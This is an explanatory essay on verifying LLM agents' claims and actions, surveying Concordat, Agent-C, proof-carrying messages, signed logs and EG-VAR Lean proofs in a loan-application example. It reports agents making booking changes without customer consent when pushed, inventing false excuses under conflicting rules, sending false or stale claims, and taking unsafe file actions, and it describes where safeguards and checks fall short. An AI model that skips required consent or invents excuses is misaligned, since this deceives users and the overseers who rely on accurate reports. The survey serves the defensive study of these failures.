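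Building a sound checker for ordinary prose would be difficult. The words "The applicant earns 4" could continue as "4,000 a month" or "4% more than last year", so the checker must judge a sentence before knowing what it will claim. Nagy and colleagues note that even for programs, no algorithm can always decide whether an acceptable completion exists, so their system uses approximations. Speed is another obstacle. *Truth-Aware Decoding* estimates that checking 50,000 possible tokens at each of 128 steps would take 256 seconds, or about 8 seconds if the checker can skip most of them.

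### Enforcing the order of steps

Many rules in regulated work specify the order of steps, such as identifying the customer before opening the file or getting consent before making a change. Designers usually write such rules into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), an open-source library, takes the choice away from the model. It borrows from typestate and session types, two methods programmers use to specify which operations are allowed at each point in a program or conversation.

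With Concordat, a developer describes the agent's job as a set of states and lists the tools legal in each. A refund agent, for example, starts with only a tool for verifying the customer's identity. If verification succeeds, the agent gets a tool for proposing a refund, which a person must then approve or reject. On every turn, the model receives only the tools legal in the current state. If it calls another tool, Concordat returns an error before the call has any effect. Concordat also rejects a modified version of the agent that could reach the "refunded" state without human approval.

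Sikaroudi tested the library on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. Sikaroudi told the simulated customers to push back the first time the agent asked, with words such as "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if it asked again. The standard agent changed bookings without this consent in 13 of 50 tasks with the model gpt-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. The Concordat agent never did so with either model. With gpt-4.1, the Concordat agent completed 22 tasks and the standard agent completed 20. With Haiku, the Concordat agent completed 105 runs and the standard agent completed 112. Neither difference was statistically significant.

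The benchmark's scoring missed most of the violations it could have caught. In one set of Haiku runs, the standard agent broke the rule in 13 tasks but still got full marks in 8 of them, because the final bookings were as expected. When the simulated customers were cooperative, neither agent broke the rule. A vendor who tests only with cooperative customers and checks only outcomes could therefore honestly report that the instructions are enough.

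The Concordat agent could only have scored zero, though, because the count of violations uses the same test as the library, which unlocks the booking tools when the customer's message contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah". As Sikaroudi points out, "yes, but not that one" would also unlock them. Since a "yes" unlocks all the tools that change bookings, an agent could also describe one change, get consent and then make a different one. Sikaroudi recommends a confirmation button for real use.

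*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that can enforce rules comparing the details of different steps. Under one rule, an agent may open an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer who owns that order. When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the record of earlier calls and runs a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. If the extended record can no longer satisfy the rules, the model has to try again. After a fixed number of failures, the system issues a harmless error message instead.

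Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C lets through. They assume that no other process changes the database in the meantime. In tests on retail and airline tasks, compliance was 100% with all five models, even when simulated customers tried to get the agent to break the rules. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in only 23.5% of those hostile retail conversations.

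Yet the agents under Agent-C completed only about 35% to 80% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. The system can stop an agent from refunding the wrong card, but it can't ensure that the agent understood what the customer wanted. Completion rates were mostly higher than those of unrestricted agents. For one model on the retail tasks, the rate rose from 25.5% to 53.3%. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, which counts a task as complete only if the agent also obeyed the rules.

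Similar methods work for conversations between agents. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a language for describing a whole workflow, and software derives each agent's part from that description. The result can't deadlock, meaning the agents never all wait for each other. The paper describes the language models themselves as "non-verifiable" components.

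Structured conversation seems to help agents reach correct answers. In *MASBench*, Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026) divided the evidence for each question between two agents, so that neither could answer alone. Making the agents label each message as a request, evidence or a final answer raised the average scores of all five models tested. GPT-5-nano's rose from 43.4 to 49.7 out of 100, on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. In a harder task, five agents had to find a meeting time without revealing their calendars. GPT-5-nano succeeded in 2% of cases when the agents had a shared format for remembering earlier proposals, and in 42% when they also had to follow a fixed sequence of searching, proposing and voting. These results are a good reason to use such rules, but agents that follow them can still fail most of the time.

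### Rules that leave no honest answer

Message constraints can also lead an agent to make false statements. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, gave banking agents rules that no honest reply could satisfy. For example, an agent had to help with a billing question, but it couldn't open the bill, step out of its role or explain what was stopping it. In 6 of 8 long conversations, the agent invented excuses, such as audit restrictions and technical faults.

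Each excuse stayed within the permitted steps of the workflow, so software that enforced those steps wouldn't block it. Giving the agent the correct information didn't reliably help once it had begun to make things up. By contrast, Rodríguez and colleagues found no invented excuses in 360 turns where honest replies were still available.

The evidence comes from one model, GPT-4o, and from conflicts the researchers created deliberately. They argue that ordinary safeguards and a routine system failure can together produce the same kind of conflict. That seems plausible, because different teams often write the rules on privacy, tone and procedure without checking whether an agent can follow them all at once.

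Concordat checks the workflow for dead ends by verifying that every state can lead to a final outcome. This ensures that the agent always has a permitted next step, but that step may not be honest. If the loan workflow requires an income figure and the pay slip is blank, the only message the agent is permitted to send is one with a made-up number. Designers can prevent this by letting the agent abstain or hand over to a person from every state. An assessor can test for the problem by submitting a blank pay slip.

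### Whether the sender believes the message

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem in the 1990s, when they designed standard languages for software agents from different makers to communicate. The best known were KQML and a later standard from FIPA, an industry body. Each message had a type, such as "inform" or "request", whose formal definition referred to the agents' beliefs and intentions. Under the FIPA standard, an agent could properly inform another that an applicant earns 4,000 only if it believed this itself. Researchers called this the sincerity condition.

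In *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998), Munindar Singh objected that outsiders can't see what an agent believes and therefore can't tell whether it has complied. Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages*, examined what it would take to define messages so that an independent observer could determine whether an agent conformed. A verifiable guarantee has to meet the same demand, because a supervisor can't enforce a rule that nobody outside the system can check.

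Language models make the problem harder. Older agents often had an explicit list of beliefs that someone with access to the program could inspect. Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) point out in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification* that agents built on language models have no such list. The paper proposes translating an agent's statements into logic and checking whether they contradict each other or the rules of the conversation. This could catch an agent that reports an income of 3,400 in one message and 4,000 in the next, but not one that consistently reports the wrong income.

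*Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) checks agents' proposed actions against formal conditions but gives no formal meaning to their messages and announcements. According to the paper, doing so would require, among other things, "a truth and ambiguity policy", which the design doesn't yet have.

Even a perfect test of sincerity would not guarantee truth, because an agent that copies 4,000 from a forged pay slip may sincerely believe it. Singh instead proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. Under this definition, an agent that reports an income of 4,000 commits itself to that figure, whatever it believes, and others can record the commitment and hold the agent's operator to it. This helps a lender because an auditor can compare the recorded figure with payroll records, which is not possible with a belief.

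## Tying each claim to recorded evidence

An operator's commitment to its agent's statements helps an auditor months later, but an agent receiving a statement must decide immediately whether to act on it. It can decide more safely if the message carries evidence recorded by someone other than the sender. In the loan example, the third agent would receive the income figure with a signed record of the lookup that produced it.

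### Why a valid signature doesn't make a message true

Most agent systems can already check who sent a message. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard format for messages between agents, lets an agent's owner sign a description of the agent, and secure web connections identify the server at the other end. These checks stop a stranger from posing as the agent that reads the documents. But that agent's credentials remain valid even if it misreads a pay slip, reports a lookup it never made, or obeys instructions that an attacker hid in a document. Bravish Ghosh of Cygnux Labs points out in *PCM* that a lying agent can sign its lie with its own key.

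Necula made a similar objection about computer programs in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). A computer must check whether a program from an outside source is safe to run. A signature can show that a trusted person wrote the program, but Necula called relying on signatures weak because of its "dependency on personal authority". Even trusted people make mistakes, and some act in bad faith.

Necula's alternative doesn't require the receiver to trust the program's author. The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may read. The author attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy, and the receiver runs a small program to check the proof. Finding the proof can be hard, but checking it is quick and needs no cryptography. If someone alters the program or the proof, the check usually fails. If it still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the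 policy.

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages, takes its name and division of labour from Necula's proof-carrying code: the sender supplies evidence, and the receiver checks it with a small program. Logic alone cannot prove that a payroll system returned 4,000 last Tuesday, so the evidence consists of signed records. The receiver must therefore rely on the honesty of a separate recording service. Necula wanted to avoid this kind of dependence, but it is an improvement on relying on the agent whose statement is in doubt.

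### One message from start to finish

In the example that Ghosh uses throughout, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81, and states that a person called Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for that order. The message comes about as follows:

1. Before agent A uses a tool, it has to ask the signer, a separate service that the agent can't control. The signer decides whether the call is allowed and writes its decision into a log that the agent can't edit.
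2. Agent A asks for permission to request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour. Such requests need a person's approval, so the signer asks Alice and logs both the request and her answer.
3. Important tool calls run on another service, the executor, which reports the result straight to the signer. If the agent runs a tool itself, the signer logs the result but marks it as the agent's own report.
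4. Agent A writes its message and attaches the log records behind each claim. The signer adds the time and a one-time number and signs the whole message. Agent A never holds a key.
5. Agent B checks the signature and the records against keys that it stored in advance, so it doesn't have to contact the signer. It also checks that the refund stays within Alice's limit and that the message isn't a repeat of an old one.
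6. Agent B marks each claim proven, unproven or failed. It then accepts the message, accepts it with a warning that something in it is unproven, or rejects it.

In a demonstration, agent B accepts the $120 refund and rejects a request for $500. Agent A also says that the refund software passed its tests but attaches no record, so agent B marks the claim as unproven and treats it as agent A's assertion.

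The agent's own report never counts as proof of a claim, because the process that may have gone wrong also wrote the report. The signer marks each result according to who delivered it, so an agent can't pass off its own report as independent evidence. In Ghosh's tests, all 72 claims backed only by the agent's own report came out unproven. Half of those claims restated honest ones, so the rule also leaves honest agents' claims unproven.

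Agents choose the labels of their own tool calls. An early draft of the protocol accepted an approval record on its own, so a misleading label could make a person's approval of one action look like approval of another. The current version requires three linked records: the approval, the request the person answered and the decision that named the actual call.

### How a log shows that it contains a record

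The log uses hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from data. Changing one digit of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash. The log hashes every record, then repeatedly combines neighbouring hashes into new ones until only one remains. The signer signs this last hash, called the root.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, give an example with seven records, numbered 0 to 6. To show that record 3 is in the log, the sender supplies the record and three fingerprints: *c* for record 2, *g* for records 0 and 1 together, and *l* for records 4 to 6. The receiver calculates:

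```
d    = hash(record 3)
h    = hash(c, d)
k    = hash(g, h)
root = hash(k, l)
```

If the result equals the signed root, record 3 is in the log exactly as the sender presented it. This inclusion proof stays short as the log grows, needing only about 20 fingerprints for a million records. A similar calculation shows that a newer root extends an older one, so the log's operator can't change earlier records undetected.

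The calculation works just as well for a false record as for a true one. Laurie and colleagues write that logs of the certificates that identify websites "do not themselves prevent misissuance". A false certificate gets into the log like any other, but the website's owner can then find it. They also warn that an operator could show different versions of the log to different people, so users have to trust the operator. Ghosh's protocol can reduce this risk with outside witnesses, who countersign a root only if it is consistent with every earlier root they have seen.

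### The test with 712 false messages

Ghosh generated 926 messages from real runs of software tests, web requests, file writes and human approvals, and labelled each one according to what had happened. 712 were false. Some reported events that never took place, or reported a failure as a success. Others carried altered records or records from another agent's session, repeated an old message, or applied an approval beyond its terms. One group used unusual spellings of addresses and numbers that different programs read differently.

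For comparison, Ghosh built models of six deployed protocols from their specifications. The table shows how many messages a receiver would accept under each.

| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted (of 712) | Honest messages accepted (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A) | 712 | 83 |
| A signed description of the sender (A2A with Agent Cards) | 712 | 83 |
| The sender's signature and the intended receiver (uAgents) | 702 | 83 |
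| The sender's signature, the time and repeats (RFC 9421) | 682 | 83 |
| Whether the records are in a known log (SCITT) | 550 | 83 |
| Signed authority for a purchase (Verifiable Intent) | 509 | 67 |
| Signed authority for a purchase (AP2) | 504 | 67 |
| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | 365 | 67 |
| Records tied to each claim (Proof-Carrying Messages) | 10 | 69, plus 12 accepted as unproven |

Checking the sender's identity caught almost nothing, because the false claims came from the real senders. SCITT, an internet standard for signed statements in logs, caught 162 false messages with forged or misplaced evidence. But it has no rule about which record supports which claim, so it accepted false claims with genuine records attached. The two payment protocols caught most of the false claims about authority but none of the 450 about tests, websites and files, which they weren't designed to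 check. They also rejected some false approvals only because the dataset lacked details needed for the checks. Ghosh estimates that a fairer count of the false messages AP2 accepted would be 553 instead of 504.

Of the 712 false messages, the new protocol accepted 10 (1.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 2.6%), rejected 626 and flagged 76 as unproven. A receiver that ignored the flag would have acted on 86 of them, about 12%.

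The 1.4% figure is the share of lies that the protocol failed to flag. Residual error is the share of accepted claims that are false, and it was about 12%, because 10 of the 84 messages the protocol accepted without a flag were false. The test was designed so that more than three quarters of the messages were lies, so residual error would be much lower in a system where most messages are true. An assessor needs to know which of the two rates a vendor is quoting.

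Ghosh set four hypotheses before the first run, and two failed. One predicted that the protocol would accept no lies. The other predicted that it would prove at least 99% of honest claims that had independent records, but it proved 76 of 78, or 97.4%. In both misses, an agent truthfully said it had reached a website, but the website had returned a "page not found" error. The executor logged this as a failed call, so the receiver rejected the message. Another 35 true messages used unusual spellings of addresses, file names or numbers. The protocol accepted 5, flagged 12 and rejected 18.

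The hypotheses that held were about the agent's own reports and the agreement between checkers. Two separately written checkers gave the same verdict on all 926 messages. This matters because a liar could otherwise look for the more lenient one.

The error rate is low partly because Ghosh repaired the protocol after seeing earlier results. In the first version of the test, the protocol accepted 23 of 687 lies. Some of these used a person's approval of a $5 refund to support a $50 refund. Ghosh changed the rules to stop 13 of the 23, added 47 messages to test the changes and ran the test again. A new set of lies written by someone else would be a harder test. Ghosh also designed the protocol, chose the kinds of lies, built the models of its competitors and ran everything on one Mac. No public timestamp shows that the test plan predates the results.

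Attaching evidence to claims adds modest overhead. A message with one claim and its evidence takes up 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, roughly 7 to 13 times as much as the same message without evidence. Checking takes about a millisecond, and the sender waits about a second for a signed root that covers its latest records.

### What "proven" leaves open

All ten accepted lies relied on stale evidence. In five, the sender cited a passing run of software tests, although someone had since changed the code and the tests had then failed. In the other five, an agent had written a file twice and cited the first version. The records were genuine, but a proven claim in this protocol means only that an event took place, not that its result still holds. In the loan example, a record that the payroll system returned 4,000 in January would still count as proof after a pay cut in March.

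Ghosh recommends that receivers set a maximum age for evidence, measured from the oldest record attached, because a sender can add newer ones. If the time something last changed is known, the receiver can refuse evidence from before then. For files, the receiver can compare the fingerprint in the record with the file it holds, and a match rules out a change since the record was made.

A future version might make the sender attach every record from its session since the event, which would add about a kilobyte per record. The recipient would then see a later test failure in the same session. The records still wouldn't show the pay cut, because the employer's decision never enters the agent's log. The lender would have to query the payroll system again, and would learn only what the system held at that moment.

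The sender also chooses which records to disclose, so the protocol can't prove that something didn't happen. For example, an agent that found two pay slips could attach only the record of the better one. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that checks for absence by searching all the recorded tool calls. This requires access to the complete record and can't detect calls that were never recorded.

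### Who has to be honest

The security proofs in *PCM* assume that the signer records events honestly and keeps its keys secret, and that the executor reports what it really ran. Both services are therefore part of the trusted base. In the current version, one key signs the messages, the approvals and the log's roots, so anyone who copied it could forge all three. An executor that logged one type of call under the name of another could also make a false claim count as proven. The protocol still leaves an assessor much less to inspect, because the model, its instructions and its planning software are outside the trusted base.

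Basu proposes another design, in which the software that runs the agent carries out the tool calls and signs a receipt for each with a secret key that the model can't read. The receipts make it possible to detect when a model cites a lookup it never made. However, anyone who checks a receipt needs the same key, and could use it to forge one. The company that operates the agent also controls the signing software.

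*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the signing into a separate process, which records whether each call succeeded, failed, crashed or never ran. In a test with planted faults, it classified all 40 calls correctly. Maxwell states that the system gives no protection against a tool that reports success but gives a false account of what it did. *CATP* (2026), a design for signed records of what an agent had permission to do, similarly acknowledges that a receipt can't independently prove that the host computer was honest or the order in which it did things.

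In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) assigns the recording to the service that the agent calls. In the loan example, the payroll provider would sign a receipt for the lookup, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor its operator could forge the receipt. Figuera compares the service to notaries and to the witnesses whose seals appear on Mesopotamian clay contracts, because each recorder is present at the event but independent of the parties.

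In theory, this arrangement is the most convincing for a regulated firm, because the provider has its own reputation to protect. But it works only if providers take part, and according to Figuera, adoption in 2026 "is zero". A provider could also collude with the operator. A log could return only ten receipts when it holds twenty, and each of the ten would still pass every check.

### A genuine record of a wrong pay slip

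Even if every signer is honest, the records don't show whether the documents they describe are accurate. If the agent copies 4,000 from a forged pay slip, the log correctly shows exactly which file the agent opened and when, but not what the employer pays.

A lender can detect a misread pay slip by comparing the agent's figure with a record of the slip. Ghosh's protocol wouldn't catch this error as it stands, because none of its four types of claim covers income. They cover only whether a set of tests passed, a person approved something, an agent reached a web address, or an agent wrote a file. A lender would have to add a new type with an exact rule for reading the figure from the record. That is simple if the payroll system returns a labelled number, but a scanned pay slip would need a model to read it, and that model could misread it too.

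Maxwell uses a small language model instead of fixed types to compare an agent's ordinary prose with its receipts. In a test on 60 live conversations, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 supported ones. A lender may therefore have to choose between exact checks on a few kinds of statement and unreliable checks on many.

A genuine document from an authoritative source can still be wrong. A credit report may list a debt that the applicant disputes, and a land register may lag behind a sale. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues note in *RFC 9943*, the SCITT standard, that a signature may still verify after people have found the signed information unreliable, because withdrawing individual statements is hard. If a file contains two authentic, signed credit reports that conflict, the lender still has to decide which one to believe.

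Other fields that use signed data have the same limit. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), from the web standards body W3C, describes a format for signed digital documents such as diplomas and licences. An employer could also use it for a digital pay slip. W3C writes that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". The format has since become a full standard, as Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard* reports, but this doesn't change what the signature proves.

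Content credentials, which are signed histories of images, can't rule out a false caption or a staged scene. Programs on a blockchain have a similar problem. They can't look up outside facts such as a share price, so they rely on data feeds. The blockchain preserves what the feed supplied and who signed it, but if the price is wrong, every participant gets the same wrong price and the program pays out based on it.

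Lenders and data feeds can both require a second source, but the sources have to be independent. Maxwell's system tries to recognise web pages that repeat one original story, so that three copies don't count as three sources. It merged every set of lightly edited copies. When rewriting changed about 30% of the words, it merged only 40% of the sets, and at about 45% it merged none. Comparing the wording of documents therefore can't establish that they are independent. To establish that, someone has to know where the information in each document came from.

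*Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (IEEE Security & Privacy, 2025), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes data integrity as the part of data security that engineers have never properly solved. Schneier imagines a personal AI assistant negotiating a bank loan and writes that the bank will want "some sort of proof that the data are complete and accurate". Signed records provide only part of that proof, because accuracy depends on the source, and completeness depends on whether the source or the sender left anything out.

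### Tracing the error afterwards

Defenders of these systems mostly accept that records don't guarantee truth, but argue that records make those responsible for them accountable. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, write that signatures can't guarantee that data are truthful, but let a regulator trace a suspicious record to the agent responsible. In their design, agents sign records of their prompts, responses and tool calls. A regulator's system collects these in batches of 128 and stores each batch's root on a blockchain that only authorised organisations can use. Software on the blockchain can then apply penalties, such as taking an agent's deposit or removing its permissions. Birkholz and colleagues similarly write that transparency doesn't prevent dishonesty by the people who issue signed statements, but it "holds them accountable".

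The loan example shows why this is a good reply. Without records, the lender knows only that the file lists 4,000 and the applicant earns 3,400. Records let an investigator open the pay slip the agent used. If it shows 3,400, the agent misread it, and the agent's operator has to explain the error. If it shows 4,000 and has the employer's valid signature, the employer has to explain it. If the signature is missing or false, the applicant comes under suspicion, and the lender has to explain why its system accepted the slip. The investigator can also find every other file that relied on the same employer's records or the same version of the agent, and correct those files before more loans go wrong.

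The results of such an investigation depend on who wrote the records. In Hu and colleagues' design, agents sign their own reports, which Ghosh's protocol would treat only as the agents' own claims. A signature identifies the agent that made a report, but an investigator would need other evidence to discover that the report was false.

Accountability also starts only once someone notices an error. The logs for website certificates work well in this respect because a website's owner knows which certificates it ordered and has good reason to look for others. Nobody checks a lender's log for false pay slips in this way, because the applicant benefits from them and the employer never sees the log. The lender could send a sample of the recorded figures to employers for confirmation. Otherwise it may discover the false income only when the borrower stops paying, which is too late for the records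 to prevent the loss.

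## Proving a conclusion from recorded data

A record can show that a payroll system returned 4,000, but a lender needs a conclusion drawn from that figure, such as whether the applicant meets the debt limit. An agent with the right figure can still add up the wrong column, omit a condition, or ignore the figure, relying instead on what its model learned in training. Ren's EG-VAR tries to prevent this by requiring a Lean proof that derives the answer from the values a tool returned. The system labels the answer VERIFIED if the proof checker accepts the proof, and abstains otherwise.

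### The four layers of EG-VAR

EG-VAR has four layers. Ren has tested them only on questions about single tables.

- **The tool layer** is ordinary software that runs a fixed set of queries, such as looking up a cell or adding up a column. It writes each result into a Lean file as a fact that proofs may use. The model can request a query but cannot write such a fact itself.
- **The lifts** are rules that state what a result means in the world. For example, a tool may report that the highest number in an "incidence rate" column is in the row whose "state" cell reads "alabama". A lift for that table turns this into the statement that Alabama has the highest rate. One table of country populations has 63 lifts. If no lift fits a question, no proof can succeed, and the system abstains.
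- **The proof checker** is Lean's kernel. It checks that the answer follows from the facts and the lifts, and no answer gets the VERIFIED label without its approval.
- **The model** chooses the queries, proposes an answer and writes the proof. Nobody has to trust it, because the proof checker rejects a faulty proof and returns an error message, after which the model can try again.

The system also needs a formal goal, which is the user's question translated into logic. In some tests the goals were supplied in advance, and in others a model wrote them while the system was running.

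The lifts are part of the trusted base. Ren calls them "audited", but the auditing was mostly automated. A Claude model drafted the lifts and the ready-made goals, a GPT-5.4 agent reviewed them, and Lean checked that they were well-formed. Ren looked at acceptance rates and recurring faults in whole batches, but did not edit individual entries. A lender would need stricter control, because a lift for a payroll table might equate the "monthly pay" column with a person's regular income. If that column includes one-off bonuses, every proof that uses the lift will contain the same mistake.

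### One question from table to proof

One of Ren's tables lists punishments by tribunals of the Spanish Inquisition. It counts executions in person and executions in effigy, in which the tribunal burned a figure in place of an absent or dead person.

| Tribunal | Executions in person | Executions in effigy |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba | 17 | 19 |
| Valencia | 2 | 0 |

The question is how many more executions of both kinds Córdoba had than Valencia. EG-VAR answers it as follows:

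1. The formal goal asks for an answer and four totals, one for each tribunal and type of execution. It requires the answer to equal Córdoba's two totals minus Valencia's two totals.
2. The model requests the four totals, and the tool layer returns 17, 19, 2 and 0. It writes each into the Lean file as a fact about the table's cells.
3. A lift turns each fact into a statement about a tribunal, for example that Córdoba's executions in effigy total 19.
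4. The model proposes 34 and writes a proof that combines the four statements.
5. The proof checker verifies each step, including the sum (17 + 19) − (2 + 0) = 34.
6. The system takes the number 34 out of the accepted proof and publishes it as VERIFIED.

Anyone with the Lean file, the lifts and the supporting library can repeat the check without running a model. But Ren's audit script recognises the tool layer's facts by the pattern of their names. If a dishonest operator changed a 17 to 71 in the file and redid the proof, the script would still accept the proof. An auditor should also rerun the queries on the original table, or compare the values with a signed log that the operator can't edit.

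### What the two theorems guarantee

Ren's first theorem is that every observation used to prove a VERIFIED answer comes from a tool call that took place, and that anything else the proof assumes is in EG-VAR's fixed library, Lean's standard axioms or the lifts for that table. The second is that every step in an accepted proof is valid, given those assumptions.

Both theorems hold for any model, however unreliable, provided that Lean's kernel, the fixed library of about 1,000 lines, the lifts and the software that runs the tools are all correct. Neither theorem proves that the formal goal means the same as the user's question.

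The argument for the first theorem relies partly on a manual code review. Ren lists nine places where the Python program can write a fact into the Lean file, and argues from the code that each observation follows a successful tool call. No proof checker has verified this argument. It applies to one version of the program, so a vendor who changes the program has to repeat the review.

EG-VAR also grades evidence as verified, supported, plausible or speculative. A proof can lower a grade but never raise one, so a conclusion's grade can't be higher than that of its weakest premise. For example, if a payroll query verifies an applicant's basic pay, but a model guesses that the overtime will continue and grades this as plausible, any conclusion that depends on both is at most plausible.

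The grades describe the kind of evidence behind a claim, not its probability. A conclusion drawn from ten verified premises still counts as verified, even though each premise adds a small chance of error.

### Tests with the formal goal supplied

Ren based all three evaluations on TableBench, a public collection of questions about tables. The first used 120 questions selected as unambiguous, each with a ready-made formal goal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 107 correctly from the table alone and 114 with the same tools as EG-VAR. EG-VAR, using the same model, answered all 120 correctly.

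The goals contributed a lot to the six extra correct answers. One question asked which "time" had the lowest local magnitude, a measure of earthquakes. The model with tools gave the time of day, 08:36, while the answer key had the date, 27 November 1954. EG-VAR's goal already specified that "time" meant the date. Ren acknowledges that both the goal and the proof checking contributed to this result. The test shows what EG-VAR can do once someone has translated the question correctly, but the model with tools had to interpret it unaided.

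The second evaluation used the tables described earlier, in which planted false values contradicted what the models had learned in training. The results table shows how many of 20 questions each setup answered according to the altered data.

| Setup | Sonnet 4.6, large changes | Sonnet 4.6, small changes | Haiku 4.5, large changes | Haiku 4.5, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | 16 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
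| With tools | 16 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| EG-VAR | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

In one table, Ren changed Egypt's population to 12. Sonnet looked up both countries, received 12 for Egypt and 25,252,000 for Yemen, and answered that Egypt had more people. It did so in all three runs, even when the question began with "According to the table below". EG-VAR answered Yemen each time.

The advantage over ordinary tools is narrow. Haiku, the weaker model, followed every altered table with the tools alone. Sonnet's remaining errors all concerned country populations or whether Madrid or Berlin has the larger economy. Before the test, Ren predicted that large changes would mislead the model that had tools in at least three of five subject areas. This happened in only one, and Ren then designed the version with smaller changes.

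Sonnet's response was correct about the real world, though, and a careful employee who read that Egypt had 12 inhabitants would also question the table. Following the source exactly removes this common-sense check, so a lender would need separate software to flag implausible values before they are used in a proof.

### When a model writes the goal

The third evaluation is the closest to real use because a model translated each of the 120 questions into a formal goal, although the lifts were still ready-made.

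| Outcome | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 84.2% | 87.5% |
| Different but defensible reading of the question | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Error in the benchmark | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Formalization error | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Abstention after the checker rejected the proofs | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Model failed to produce a goal or finish a proof | 4.2% | 0.0% |

Sonnet's 3.3% error rate is based on 4 errors in 120 questions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 8%. The figures for Opus are weaker evidence than they look, because Ren reran only the nine questions on which Sonnet had made a formalization error or failed to finish. The figures hold only if Opus would have matched Sonnet on the other 111. Newer models may do better than either, but questions from loan officers would probably be less clear than these. The test questions had been selected for clarity, and five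 of Sonnet's answers still differed from the key because of an ambiguity.

All four of Sonnet's formalization errors carried the VERIFIED label. The appendix states that the kernel accepted these proofs, and acceptance is what triggers the label. The errors were:

- A question asked how many hurricanes occurred in September. The goal required the month cell to read exactly "September", although the column had entries such as "September 1979". The answer was 9 instead of 19.
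- A question asked for the average market value of the top five oil and gas companies. The goal left out "top five" and averaged all the oil and gas companies in the table.
- A question asked about total goals by footballers. The goal used the column for league goals, which gave a difference of 6 instead of 7.
- A question asked about high mountains in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The goal left out the country and added a condition that every mountain in the table met.

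Neither theorem failed in these cases. Each answer followed logically from real tool results, but it answered a different question from the one the user had asked.

These cases also give a rough residual error rate. At least 110 of Sonnet's answers were labeled VERIFIED, and 4 of them (3.6%) were formalization errors. The rate rises to about 8% if the five alternative readings are also counted as wrong, which a user who asked the question in its ordinary sense might well do.

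### Which failures an auditor would notice

Ren argues that the system's remaining failures are "not silent hallucinations" because people can measure and audit them. This is true of the eight questions for which Sonnet produced no accepted proof, since the user sees that the system abstained and can ask a person instead.

The formalization errors are harder to notice because they come with the same label and the same kind of proof file as a correct answer. Ren calls such mistakes "silent" when discussing how to reduce them in the appendix. An auditor can find them only by comparing the question with the formal goal.

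The system's log sometimes makes this easier. For the hurricanes, it recorded that the goal required an exact match. For the oil companies, it recorded the choice of a plain average. But for the mountains, it wrongly recorded that the goal included a condition on the country. An auditor who relied on the log would have passed that answer. Software could detect such contradictions by comparing each log entry with the goal, and Ren lists this as future work.

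The auditor also doesn't know which four answers are wrong. To find them all, the auditor must read about 110 goals written in Lean, or about 28 per error. This is still better than auditing an ordinary chatbot, because a formal goal shows exactly which column and conditions the system used. But "auditable" here means that a person who reads Lean could find the error with enough work, not that the user would see a warning.

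Ren's software can also have three models write the goal independently, which could turn some silent errors into abstentions. Ren has not yet tested this option. It should help with random slips, but less so if a question's wording misled all three models in the same way.

### Proofs about an agent's actions

Similar methods can check what an agent does. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) separates computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification, from semantic verification, which would show that the output is correct about the world. Koomullil attempts only computational verification.

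One of its certificates covers an agent's actions. Before an action, software checks a precondition, for example that the loan file contains a recent income record and a ratio of at most 43%. It then carries out the action and checks a postcondition, such as that exactly one letter went to the right applicant. Certificates for several actions form a chain, in which each action must start from the state the previous one left. Checking the precondition can prevent a bad action, but an error that only the postcondition catches is found after the action, when the letter may already have gone out.

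Koomullil tested the method on an agent that managed files in an isolated folder. Koomullil originally planned to trick the agent with hidden instructions, but the model, GPT-5, refused more than 95% of the time, so the test used 18 unsafe actions inserted directly, such as opening a system password file or deleting another user's documents. The proof-based check blocked 12 of them (67%), while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5 (28%). Neither blocked any of six legitimate actions.

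The software enforced every rule it had but missed the 95% target because the rules had gaps. Five of the six missed actions were deletions within the permitted limit of five, so they arguably broke no rule. The other moved a recently changed file, and no rule covered the age of files that the agent moves.

Koomullil reports that 17 of the 46 proof components, including all those for actions, depend on no axioms. This result could easily lead a buyer to overlook the guarantee's assumptions, which are in definitions that people wrote, such as what counts as a recent income record. Koomullil explains that such a proof does not guarantee that "the property is the right one".

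### When a model supplies the facts

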